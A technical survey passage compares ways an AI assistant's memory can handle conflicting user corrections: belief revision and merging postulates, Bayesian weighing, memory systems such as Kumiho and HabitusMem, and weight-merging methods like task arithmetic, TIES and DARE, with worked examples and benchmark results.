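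Park claims to prove five AGM postulates (Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality). He also claims to prove two of Hansson's postulates for bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which allow a system to drop an entry only if it helped imply the retracted statement. Superexpansion and Subexpansion remain open because they would require a suitable ranking of entries. Park suggests ranking preferences by recency, facts by supporting evidence and inferences by confidence scores, but has not shown that these rankings combine into one ordering. Doyle's theorem suggests that combining them will be hard in general.

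The proofs rely on a very simple logic in which each stored statement consists of an item, a field and a value, such as "colour preference, summary, cool tones". The statements are logically independent, so none implies or contradicts another. This makes Extensionality trivial, since two statements are equivalent only if they are identical. Using this logic also avoids a known problem, since description logics, the richer languages behind many knowledge graphs, can't satisfy the AGM postulates.

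But a logic in which stored statements can't contradict each other can't represent conflicting corrections. It treats "warm tones" and "cool tones" as consistent, so Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both. Kumiho replaces one with the other, so Park's main example violates Vacuity as he states it. A rule allowing only one current preference would make the two contradictory, but Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things the logic can't express.

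The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment have a similar gap. Suppose one version contains both "short replies" and "British spelling". If the user retracts the first, Kumiho also removes the second, which violates both postulates because "British spelling" never helped to imply "short replies". Park concedes in the proof of Relevance that adding the lost entry back "does not by itself restore" the retracted one, but treats storage in the same version as a sufficient connection. Kumiho could avoid the problem by storing one statement per item, which Park offers as an option.

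Kumiho also doesn't handle conflicts that arise only when several entries are taken together. Retracting a statement removes nothing if several entries jointly imply it but none contains it. Park chose this design to keep the system fast. The clash among the three corrections about meeting summaries would therefore go unnoticed unless the language model using the memory detected it.

Park tested the implementation in 49 scenarios, and Kumiho passed all of them. The scenarios covered the seven postulates in simple, multi-item, chained, time-based and adversarial cases. The adversarial cases included ten rapid changes to one item, and items named "color" and "colour". The results are good evidence that the database operations work as Park intended, but they can't fix the problems in the proofs, and the tests did not measure whether Kumiho makes an agent behave better.

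In the deployed Kumiho system, a user gave blue as a favourite colour and two days later changed it to black. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27 for black. Kumiho relies on an instruction in the agent's prompt to prefer the newer memory.

A system can retrieve the right memory and still answer incorrectly. LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a system connects a remark to a constraint from weeks or months earlier. Kumiho answered 374 of its 401 cases (93%) correctly. In 21 of the 27 failures, Kumiho had retrieved the right memory, but the model ignored it or made up details around it. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, they got a result in the mid-80% range.

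### Individual records or the whole memory?

Many memory systems return outdated information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes answers based on the current state from answers based on a superseded one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest baseline gave the current answer 20.5% of the time. StateMem, a method that explicitly tracks which information replaces which, raised this to 36.3%. Adding the same tracking to six existing memory and retrieval systems improved them by 32 to 67 percentage points. Comparison with a control matched for length and cost indicates that 15 to 32 of those points came from the tracking structure rather than the extra text.

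In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat (2026) traces such failures to the database operations that memory systems inherit, which create, read, update and delete individual records. In one example, a project deadline moves from 15 March to 20 April. The memory stores both dates and may return the old one. Later it deletes the deadline to free up space but keeps a note about lunch preferences.

Orogat's alternative, Governed Evolving Memory, judges a memory by how its whole state changes over time. It sets six conditions:

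- Queries return the latest value unless they ask for history.
- Every change obeys stored policies, and no revision makes an old value current.
- A change to one entry triggers a check of entries that depend on it.
- The history and sources of entries survive.
- The active part of memory stays within a set size.
- Each time the system retrieves an entry, the entry becomes more important and so less likely to fade.

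Orogat argues that no system built on record-level operations can meet all six conditions, but calls the supporting observations "structural claims, not theorems". One of them is true almost by definition, since an operation that only reads can't also change an entry's importance. Orogat's prototype, MemState, runs on an ordinary graph database and adds the new operations on top, so the dispute is mostly about whether the database or the software above it should enforce the conditions. The paper reports no measurements of MemState's performance.

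Two of the conditions don't suit corrections well. A system that always returns the latest value treats the latest message as right, even if the user misspoke or was going through a phase. And if importance depends on use, serious corrections that are rarely needed will lose importance. A user who writes to her mother twice a year may go months without needing "ask me before you write to my mother". MemState would keep that correction in its archive, but the assistant would have to know to look there before sending the message.

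## Weighing corrections as evidence instead of obeying the latest

AGM, natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all accept the newest correction because it is the newest. A ranked record can set a new correction aside, but only if someone has already ranked it below an older one. Another approach treats every correction as imperfect evidence of how the user wants the assistant to behave, and estimates what she wants from all of them.

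The case for weighing corrections as evidence is that a system follows them to do what the user wants, and a correction can misstate that. She may write "longer" when she means "more precise", overreact to one bad reply, or pass on a colleague's wish without saying so. If one message in ten is wrong in this way and her wishes stay the same, a system that keeps only the latest message will be wrong a tenth of the time however long she uses it, because it discards the earlier messages that could expose the error. Errors tend to cancel out when a system combines messages. With five independent messages, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

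Much of the evidence also comes from what people do, and its strength varies. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that a gift for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. They object that most memory systems store a passing remark in the same form as a wish the user has confirmed many times, so the assistant can't weigh one against the other.

A user is the authority on her own wishes, but she can still make mistakes when stating them, and she would presumably not want those mistakes to count.

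### Rejecting a correction or accepting part of it

Non-prioritised revision gives new information no special weight for being new. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* motivates this with the observation that people don't believe everything they hear.

Take a user with three corrections on record: "cite your sources", "show worked steps" and "use British spelling". Late one evening she writes, "From now on, just the answer and nothing else." Call this p. It rules out both sources and steps, so AGM revision would drop both of those requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four operators that need not do so:

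| Operator | Rule | Possible result for p |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | B?p = (B ∪ {p})!, which means adding p and then removing entries, possibly p itself, until the base is consistent | If sources and steps matter more than p, p goes. Otherwise both of them go. |
| Screened revision | Revise by p only if p is consistent with a protected core of K, and never remove anything from that core | If "cite your sources" is in the core, nothing changes. If only British spelling is, p wins. |
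| Credibility-limited revision | K?p = K∗p if p belongs to a set C of credible sentences, and otherwise K?p = K | If C leaves out requests that abolish sources, nothing changes. |
| Selective revision | K∘p = K∗f(p), where f(p) normally follows from p | If f(p) is "no worked steps", the steps go and the sources stay. |

Semi-revision in this form needs a belief base, because a belief set can't recover its earlier contents once it has taken in a contradiction.

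Screened revision protects particular requests, whatever the message. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* develops a version in which accepting a message depends instead on how much the revised state would differ from the current one. An assistant of this kind might accept "skip the steps" but reject "just the answer", which overturns two standing requests at once.

Of the four, only selective revision can accept part of a single message, and it often seems closest to what a sensible person would do. But its definition doesn't specify which part to accept. "No worked steps", "no sources" and the much weaker "no sources or no steps" all follow from p, so someone has to design f to choose among them. For retractions, the counterpart is shielded contraction, where the system gives up a statement only if it belongs to a set of retractable ones.

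As defined, these operators also ignore repetition. If the system rejects p, its state doesn't change, so it will reject p again when the user repeats it the next evening. One remedy is an operation that Konieczny and Pino Pérez call improvement, which makes p more plausible without yet accepting it, so a later request for p is more likely to succeed. The other is to keep all the messages and combine them.

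### Merging corrections as equals

Belief merging combines several belief bases when none has strict precedence over the others. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, survey the standard framework. Its input is a profile E = {K₁, …, Kₙ}, in which the same base can appear more than once, and an integrity constraint μ, which the result must satisfy. For an assistant, each base can be one correction, and μ can contain whatever is not open to negotiation, such as a length limit in the app that displays the replies. The result is written Δμ(E), and nine postulates govern it:

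| Postulate | Demand on a system that merges corrections |
|---|---|
| IC0 | Satisfy the constraint. |
| IC1 | End with something consistent, if the constraint is. |
| IC2 | If all the corrections and the constraint fit together, keep them all. |
| IC3 | Ignore differences of wording. |
| IC4 | When merging two corrections that both respect the constraint, favour neither. |
| IC5, IC6 | If two groups of corrections, merged separately, agree on some options, choose exactly those options when merging everything. |
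| IC7, IC8 | If a tighter constraint leaves some of the chosen options available, choose exactly those. |

IC4 rules out letting the latest correction override earlier ones. If one message asks for short replies and a later one asks for long replies, the result must be compatible with both messages or neither, so it can't just adopt the later one.

Revision is a special case of merging. *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* (Pigozzi, 2015) explains that merging a single base K under a constraint μ is an AGM revision of K by μ. Here, μ represents the newest correction. A designer can therefore use one operator for both revision and merging, and decide for each message whether the system must obey it as a constraint or weigh it as one more base.

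The usual way to build a merging operator is to measure how far each possible way of behaving is from each correction. The Hamming distance counts the statements on which two ways differ, so "s and w" (short replies with worked steps) is at distance 1 from "s only" and distance 2 from "neither". If a correction allows several ways, the nearest one counts. An aggregation function f then combines the distances from a way ω to all the corrections:

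d(ω, E) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

The operator selects the ways that satisfy μ and have the smallest combined distance. Suppose a user has asked for "s and w" twice and for "neither" once, and there is no constraint:

| Way of behaving | Distance to the two requests for "s and w" | Distance to "neither" | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 0, 0 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| s only | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |
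| w only | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** |
| neither | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the sum selects "s and w". Minimising the largest distance selects a compromise, in which replies have exactly one of the two features. Neither result depends on the order of the messages, whereas under AGM revision the user would get whichever she asked for last.

The sum gives a majority operator, so a group of corrections prevails if it is repeated often enough. Here, two requests for "neither" would leave all four ways tied, and a third would make "neither" win. Repetition doesn't change the largest distance, so even if the user asked for "neither" a thousand times, the two earlier requests would still be enough to produce the compromise.

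Minimising the largest distance also violates IC6. If replies must have both features or neither, a single request for "s and w" selects "s and w", while a pair of opposite requests leaves the two options tied. Both results include "s and w", so merging all three requests should select it alone, but the options remain tied because the largest distance is 2 for each. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's refinement, Gmax, breaks such ties by sorting each option's distances from largest to smallest and comparing the lists entry by entry. It selects "s and w" here because (2, 0, 0) ranks ahead of (2, 2, 0). Without the constraint, it selects the same compromise as before. Gmax satisfies all nine postulates and is an arbitration operator, a kind designed to spread dissatisfaction evenly.

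The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates the difference between majority and arbitration operators with three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. A majority operator chooses both presents and leaves the third friend very unhappy, while arbitration chooses one present and leaves all three equally dissatisfied. Sharing the dissatisfaction is a good reason for friends to compromise, but it doesn't apply when all the messages come from one user. The compromise also gives her a style of reply she never asked for. Arbitration makes more sense when several people share one assistant.

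For a single user, the sum is easier to justify because it can also be interpreted as evidence. Suppose each message specifies both features and gets each one right independently, with the same probability above one half. Then the behavior with the smallest total distance is the one that makes the messages most probable.

### Two requests for short replies and one for long

A Bayesian system starts with a probability for each thing the user might want and updates these probabilities after every message. Suppose a user wants either short or long replies, the system starts at even odds, and each message is 90% reliable, meaning that she asks for the length she wants nine times out of ten. She asks for short replies twice and then for long ones.

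If her preference is fixed, each "short" multiplies the odds in favour of short replies by 9, and the "long" divides them by 9. The odds end at 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and the order of the messages doesn't matter.

Her preference may also have changed along the way. Let b be the probability, after one message, that she wants short replies, and let c be the chance that she switches before the next. Just before the next message arrives, the probability is

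q = (1 − c) · b + c · (1 − b)

With reliability r, the new probability that she wants short replies is

after "short": r · q / (r · q + (1 − r) · (1 − q))

after "long": (1 − r) · q / ((1 − r) · q + r · (1 − q))

With r = 0.9, a switching chance of 0.3 changes the outcome completely:

| Message | Probability of "short" if the preference is fixed | Probability of "short" if it may switch (c = 0.3) |
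|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "short" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "short" | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| "long" | 0.90 | 0.19 |

After the second message, the two systems almost agree. But the second system allows for a switch before the third message, which lowers the probability of "short" from 0.95 to 0.68, and a single "long" then reverses the conclusion. The order of the messages also matters in this system. The final probability of "short" is 0.84 if the "long" comes second and 0.94 if it comes first.

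A surprisingly low switching chance is enough for this reversal. At 5%, "short" still leads after the third message, with a probability of 0.61, but at 10% its probability falls to 0.45. Once the switching chance reaches a certain threshold, no amount of history can outweigh the latest message. However often the user has said "short", the possibility of a switch keeps q below a ceiling, and a single "long" makes "long" more probable whenever q is below r. The ceiling equals r when c = r(1 − r), which is 9% for messages that are 90% reliable. For switching chances from 9% up to one half, a Bayesian system therefore always favors the latest correction. So a rule that the latest correction wins can follow from weighing the evidence, given an assumption about how often people change their minds.

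Assuming a fixed chance of change per message is crude, since people are more likely to change their minds over a year than over an afternoon. If the chance of switching in either direction is 2% a month, the chance that the preference differs after a year is about 19%. A system that uses this rate would abandon a year-old request more readily than a week-old one.

The assistant's decision should also depend on how bad each mistake would be, not just on the probabilities. The user who once said "ask me before you write to my mother" may have changed her mind. If an unwanted message to her mother is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask as long as there is more than a 1 in 21 chance that she still wants it to. Weighing mistakes this way, the assistant can keep following a rare but serious request even when it thinks the request is probably out of date.

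### HabitusMem

Lu and colleagues use the same structure to describe what a memory should contain. In their model, the user has a preference state z that changes over time, and the system sees only observations o, which include statements, choices, corrections and requests. Its belief b about the state at time t is

bₜ(zₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

The integral allows for change since the last observation, as c does in the example. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how well that state explains the new observation.

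HabitusMem uses a language model with 9 billion parameters and a trained adapter to weigh the evidence in words. The equation explains the design, but HabitusMem doesn't calculate it, and nobody sets r or c. The model reads the user's history and current request, then writes a short list of beliefs for the assistant. Each entry has a claim, the evidence for it, its status (active, superseded or retracted) and the situations in which it applies. For example, an order for oat milk may apply to only one delivery.

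Lu and colleagues tested the memory with two assistants on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change and who sometimes ask the assistant to forget things. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering a delivery, and each assistant attempted every task four times.

| Result | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% |
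| Correct answers with the best rival memory | 48.9% | 43.8% |
| Correct answers with the full history | 56.9% | about 52% |
| Tasks completed in all four attempts with HabitusMem | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Tasks completed in all four attempts with the full history | 13.0% | 11.0% |

An assistant using HabitusMem thus answers more questions correctly than one using any of the other compact memories, but fewer than one that reads the full history. HabitusMem gives the assistant much less to read, though, since the typical memory has 515 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the typical full history has about 32,000.

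These gains are weak evidence for weighing corrections, because most of them come from knowing what the user is asking about rather than from tracking how well the history supports each claim. When Lu and colleagues withheld the current request from the writer, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. When they trained a writer to produce plain bullet points without evidence, scope or status, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points. Leaving out the training examples on updating beliefs made answers slightly better with one assistant and slightly worse with the other.

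A smaller set of constructed tests directly measured how the two assistants handled a preference's status. When a later preference had replaced an earlier one, each assistant answered 9 out of 10 questions correctly. When the user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference, one answered 1 out of 10 correctly and the other 2, although the memory had recorded the retraction every time.

Retractions are also hard to handle as evidence. In one PersonaMem-v2 case, a user says, "Please forget that I love modernist architecture more than colonial styles." This is a clear instruction but almost no evidence about her taste, since she probably still loves modernist architecture. A system that only estimated her tastes would keep recommending it. Lu and colleagues therefore keep the claim and mark it as retracted, which restricts its use without making it false.

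### Moving averages

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, do calculate numbers. After each turn, their system scores the conversation on tone, reply length, emotional tone, density of information and formality. It keeps two averages of each score p. The first, SW, is the plain average over the last W turns. The second is an exponential moving average, in which older turns count for less and less:

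EMAₜ = β · EMAₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · pₜ

The working estimate is λ · SW + (1 − λ) · EMA, which the system turns into an instruction such as "Length: brief" in the assistant's prompt. If the two averages differ enough, the system registers a change of preference and can rewrite the prompt. Sun and colleagues interpret λ as a Bayesian weight, which is larger when the recent average is the more reliable of the two. The parameter β acts roughly like the switching rate, since a low value makes old turns lose weight quickly.

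Suppose a user's formality score has long been 0.2 and she suddenly starts writing at 0.7. With β = 0.9, a window of three turns and λ = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.31 after one turn and 0.41 after two. The system divides the scale into thirds, so it still prompts for informal replies after the first turn and switches to moderate formality after the second. The estimate takes 18 turns to reach the top third unless the change detector triggers.

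A more basic problem is that the system measures length and density on the assistant's own replies, so the scores can reflect the assistant's habits more than the user's wishes. If the assistant ignores a request for shorter replies, the estimated preference for length doesn't fall, because the replies are as long as before.

Sun and colleagues added their method to four existing memory systems and tested it with older, mostly small models on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. On questions about time, the best of the four systems improved from 17.6 to 23.2 with LLaMA-7B, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. On questions about a single session, it improved only from 17.2 to 17.9 with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. LoCoMo asks about the content of the conversations, so neither result shows whether the assistant followed a user's preferences. To test that, they wrote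 one five-turn dialogue in which a user switches from jokes to serious work. Human raters scored the replies on how well they suited the user, giving 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 2.2 without it. A single dialogue written for the purpose is thin evidence, but it illustrates the intended behaviour.

### Estimating reliability and change

Weighing corrections requires knowing how much each one should count. *Merging with unknown reliability* (Liberatore, 2021) shows that giving sources equal weight when their reliability is unknown is an assumption that can affect the conclusion. For example, two sources might rate how unlikely three possibilities are: A gets 3 and 0, B gets 1 and 1, and C gets 0 and 3. With equal weights, B wins with the lowest total, 2. If the first source then turns out to be twice as reliable as the second, the totals become 6 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C, so B and C tie.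 The new information contradicts nothing that was known, but it makes the conclusion less definite because the certainty about B came from assuming equal weights.

Liberatore accepts equal weights for combining the preferences of a group, where each member deserves an equal say. One user's corrections are more like witness reports, because they all concern the same thing, what she wants. For witness reports, he proposes considering every possible weighting and accepting only what holds under all of them. With two requests for "s and w" and one for "neither", this method supports no conclusion about how to behave, because if the third message has exactly twice the weight of each of the others, all four ways of behaving are tied and none can be ruled out.

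It is more useful to make the narrower assumption that one of the messages is right about everything, but it's unknown which. This leaves only "s and w" and "neither", so the assistant can ask her which she wants.

Rates of change are harder to estimate than reliabilities, because the two are difficult to tell apart. The last request in "short, short, long" may be a slip or a change of mind, and only later messages can show which. Most users will correct any one habit only a few times, so a system has to estimate its rates from other habits or other people. Those rates will be wrong for a user who changes her mind unusually often or unusually rarely.

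Weighing also makes it hard for a user to predict what a correction will do. Depending on the user's history, the same message can change the replies at once or have no visible effect. In the example with a fixed preference and 90% reliability, a user who has asked for short replies ten times must ask for long ones eleven times before a preference for long replies becomes more probable. She would see another short reply after each of the first ten requests, and could not tell whether the assistant had counted her message or missed it.

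## Writing corrections into model weights and adding them together

Obeying the latest correction, ranking corrections and weighing them as evidence usually produce a text that the model still has to follow. Zhou and colleagues found that models often break rules they can read. The machine-learning approach is to change the model's weights so that it behaves as the user asked without having to read such a text.

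A developer would turn each correction, or each group of related ones, into training examples. For "keep replies under 50 words", these might be a few hundred questions with brief answers. A system can then train an adapter on them, store it and combine it with other adapters by arithmetic.

Corrections stored in the weights take up no room in the prompt, so a reply takes no more computation for a user with 400 corrections than for a user with none. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, point out that a combined model needs no extra memory or computing time to run, and that models can be combined without further training or the original data. They also remove behaviours by subtraction, which suggests that a user could retract a correction as easily as she gave it.

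### Task vectors

Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The task vector is the difference between them:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Task arithmetic combines tasks by adding their vectors to the base model:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The developer chooses the scale λ by testing a few values on examples held back from training. With one vector and λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model.

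Ilharco and colleagues tried this on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Adding two vectors gave a single model that had, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones. Adding all eight gave 91.2%. This probably works because vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so moving the model along one hardly moves it along another. The vectors furthest from right angles were those for similar tasks, such as recognising digits from two different collections.

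*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies weight disentanglement as a necessary condition for adding vectors to work. Each vector must affect the model's output only on inputs that belong to its own task. "Use tables for sales figures" and "answer in French when I write in French" could nearly meet this condition, since they mostly apply to different requests. "Keep replies short" and "write at length" can't meet it, because both apply to every reply. So the theory explains why compatible corrections might add up well, but gives no reason to expect a sensible result from conflicting ones.

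Later methods are designed to bring training closer to this condition. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* fine-tunes a linearised version of the model, in which the output changes in proportion to changes in the weights. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) instead trains only a small part of the weights for each task.

### Taking a correction out again

To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The original model's share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead lowered the share only to 1.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

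This is a reversal rather than a retraction, because the original model did not contain the subtracted vector. Suppose a base model writes replies of 150 words, and an adapter shortens them to 50. Subtracting that adapter from the adapted model restores 150 words, as a retraction should. Subtracting it from the base model gives 250 words, so a user who only wanted to withdraw a request for brevity would get longer replies than the base model's.

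A system can avoid this by storing every adapter and subtracting exactly what it added. If it trained all adapters separately from the same base model and combined them by plain addition, removal is exact whichever correction came first, since (τ₁ + τ₂) − τ₁ = τ₂. Removal is no longer exact if the system trained the second correction on top of the first, because the second change then depends on the first. Subtraction also fails for TIES, the best-known refinement of task arithmetic, because its result isn't a sum. To remove one correction from a TIES merge, the system has to merge the remaining stored adapters again.

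### TIES and DARE

Two task vectors often push the same weight in opposite directions, and adding them then partly cancels both changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such sign conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
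2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average the changes that have the elected sign and leave out the others.

The system then scales the result and adds it to the base model. Trimming to the top 20% of changes works about as well as keeping all of them. On a set of language tasks with T5-large, separately trained models averaged 88.8, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9, so TIES recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by merging with task arithmetic.

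A sign conflict is different from a conflict between corrections. Yadav and colleagues also found sign conflicts between models trained on the same task, where the intended behaviour is presumably the same. TIES treats sign conflicts as interference between skills that are all worth keeping, and has no step that checks whether the skills are compatible.

DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, reduces collisions by chance. It sets a random share p of each vector's changes to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). A change Δ survives with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

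(1 − p) · Δ / (1 − p) = Δ

Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on what the model had learned. With 90% removed, two vectors both change a given weight only 1% of the time. The method works when fine-tuning has moved most weights by less than about 0.002, but fails after heavier training that moves them by around 0.03. DARE also keeps the expected change the same, so DARE followed by addition gives the same expected total as addition alone. It makes two corrections less likely to change the same weight, but they still pull the replies in opposite directions.

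### Fifty words or three hundred

The effect on conflicting corrections is easiest to see if a single number controls reply length. The base model writes 150 words. One correction trains an adapter that cuts the base length to 50 (−100), and a later one trains an adapter that raises the base length to 300 (+150).

- Adding gives 150 − 100 + 150 = 200 words.
- Averaging the changes gives 150 + 25 = 175 words.
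- TIES elects a plus sign, because the changes total +50. It keeps only the +150 and gives 300 words.

TIES happens to agree with the latest correction here, but only because that correction also asked for the larger change. Other histories separate the two:

| Corrections, in order | Latest wins | Add | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 300 | 300 | 200 | 175 | 300 |
| 300, 50 | 50 | 200 | 175 | 300 |
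| 50, 50 | 50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50, 50, 300 | 300 | 100 | 133 | 50 |

In the second row, the user has changed her mind and now wants short replies, but TIES gives her long ones. In the third, she has repeated a correction, and addition overshoots to an impossible length. A smaller λ would fix that row, but it would also weaken every correction she gave only once. In the last row, TIES acts as a vote weighted by size, in which two requests for short replies outweigh one for long.

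Like belief merging, all three methods disregard the order of the corrections. But a belief merging operator chooses only among ways of behaving that satisfy its constraint, while adding or averaging weights doesn't check the result against any constraint. The results of 200 and 175 words are compromises that the user never requested. In a real model, no single weight controls length. TIES applies its vote separately to each of billions of weights, so the merged model may take some weights from the "short" adapter and others from the "long" one, and nobody can tell in advance how long its answers will be.

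### Merging adapters

Merging LoRA adapters needs extra care. The system has to add the products B·A, and not the thin tables themselves. Adding the tables first would give

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither correction.

Adapters also share fewer directions than fully fine-tuned models do. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) measured how many independent directions a set of adapters covers. The combined set had about 70% as many as the sum of the adapters' separate counts, so most directions belonged to one task only. Collapsing each adapter into a single block of changes and then mixing the blocks loses many of these directions.

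Another problem is that TIES works entry by entry, so its result depends on the coordinates used to write the changes. Suppose two adapters change a pair of weights by (2, 1) and (−1, 2). With nothing trimmed, TIES returns (2, 1.5). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, applying TIES and rotating the result back gives (−0.5, 2.5), so the first weight decreases instead of increasing. Addition gives (1, 3) in both coordinate systems. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect which of two conflicting corrections wins under TIES, even though that choice has nothing to do with what the user said.

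The LoRA-specific methods look for coordinates in which merging does less damage. KnOTS (2025) places all the adapters' changes side by side and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into directions ordered by importance. It then merges the adapters using those shared directions. Core Space does this with less computation by working on the thin tables. *PGSB* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) also rotates the shared directions to fit the base model's weights.

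Liu and colleagues merged six adapters for Llama 3 8B, each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of what each adapter achieved alone. TIES on the raw changes kept 91.1% on average, compared with 92.7% in KnOTS coordinates, 92.9% in Core Space and 93.7% with PGSB. Results varied widely between tasks, and on one of the six, TIES kept only 74% and PGSB 88%.

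*CT-Merging* (Jo and Kang, 2026) therefore reports the result for the worst task as well as the average. The worst result matters more to users, since a merge that keeps nine corrections and loses the tenth has a good average. The method averages the sets of directions that the adapters use, ignoring the size of the changes, so a direction counts as shared if many adapters use it. It then gives each task's remaining directions their own scale. The results below are for eight image tasks with a small vision model, again as a percentage of each adapter's own accuracy. DC-Merge, another recent method, tries to keep the merged directions consistent with the original ones.

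| Method | Average | Worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.6% | 41.3% |
| TIES | 63.8% | 37.3% |
| KnOTS with TIES | 67.3% | 48.0% |
| Core Space | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| DC-Merge | 77.5% | 52.7% |
| CT-Merging | 80.0% | 59.3% |

With a larger vision model, CT-Merging kept 87.3% on average and 76.3% on the worst task. Results have improved considerably since 2023, but the small model still loses two fifths of its accuracy on one of only eight tasks.

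All of these adapters learned clearly separate tasks, whereas a user's corrections overlap. The closest test of merging with overlap gave less encouraging results. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) started with four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, which other people had trained for a variety of overlapping and possibly conflicting purposes. They merged random selections of these versions with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

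Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably helped. With all twelve versions merged, it improved on the base model by about 1% on average, compared with 0.1% for TIES. Two methods that work on shared directions, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, made the models worse, by 2.4% and 5.4%. Hitit and colleagues explain that such methods rely on stable directions for each task, which a mixed collection of models doesn't have, and move the weights much further from the base model. They did not test KnOTS or its 2026 successors. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that coordinates may be part of the problem, since Iso-C kept 91% of the adapters' accuracy with PGSB but only 57% on raw changes to Llama.

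The benchmarks in this study measure general knowledge and reasoning, so a merged model could score well on them even if it had lost every behavior that distinguished the twelve versions. Even the success of task arithmetic is therefore only weak evidence that the method would preserve a user's corrections.

### Merging one correction at a time

TIES and the adapter methods need all the task vectors at once, but corrections arrive over months. Continual model merging is the version of the problem in which models arrive one after another, and the system can't go back to earlier ones. Shin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging*, define it by the rule

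(mₜ, sₜ) = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, θₜ; θ₀)

where mₜ is the merged model after step t, θₜ is the newly trained model, θ₀ is the base model and s is an optional small record to help with later merges.

Plain addition needs no such record, because a running total is as good as the full list. TIES does need one, because its result can depend on whether corrections are merged together or one at a time. In the history 50, 50, 300, merging all three corrections together gives 50 words. If the system merges them as they arrive, the two requests for 50 words first combine into a single change of −100, which the +150 then outweighs, giving 300. Shin and colleagues describe the general problem as a new task competing against the whole past as if the past were one task. Repeated merging also distorts the directions of earlier tasks, so they gradually fade.

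Their method, GS3R, uses the record s to undo part of this. Most merging methods of this type force the directions of different tasks to be at right angles, which removes interference but also erases the evidence of which direction came from which task. GS3R stores what that step removed in the record, whose size doesn't grow with the number of tasks. At the next merge, it restores the old directions and sorts them by task, which is possible because directions from the same task are at right angles to each other and directions from different tasks usually aren't. It then gives every task, old or new, an equal share of the available directions. Equal shares keep later corrections from crowding out early ones, but they are the wrong outcome when the latest correction was supposed to replace an earlier one.

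Lin and Kang (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*, make the balance between old and new explicit. Their method, ODE-M, moves from the current merged model towards the new one and stops part of the way. The path bends to avoid weights at which the model performs badly on a small set of test examples. If task k has importance wₖ, the stopping point is

tₖ = wₖ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

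If all corrections are equally important, the second model counts for a half, the third for a third and the tenth for a tenth. On a straight path, a correction to 50 words and a later one to 300 give their average, 175 words. If the later correction is four times as important, t is 0.8 and the result is 250 words.

This is the first method here with a setting that could favour recent corrections, but the setting applies to the whole model. To reach 300 words, the system has to set t = 1, which replaces the merged model with the new one. That discards the 50-word limit along with British spelling and everything else in the merged model. With a ranked record, the system can set aside one entry and keep the others at full strength.

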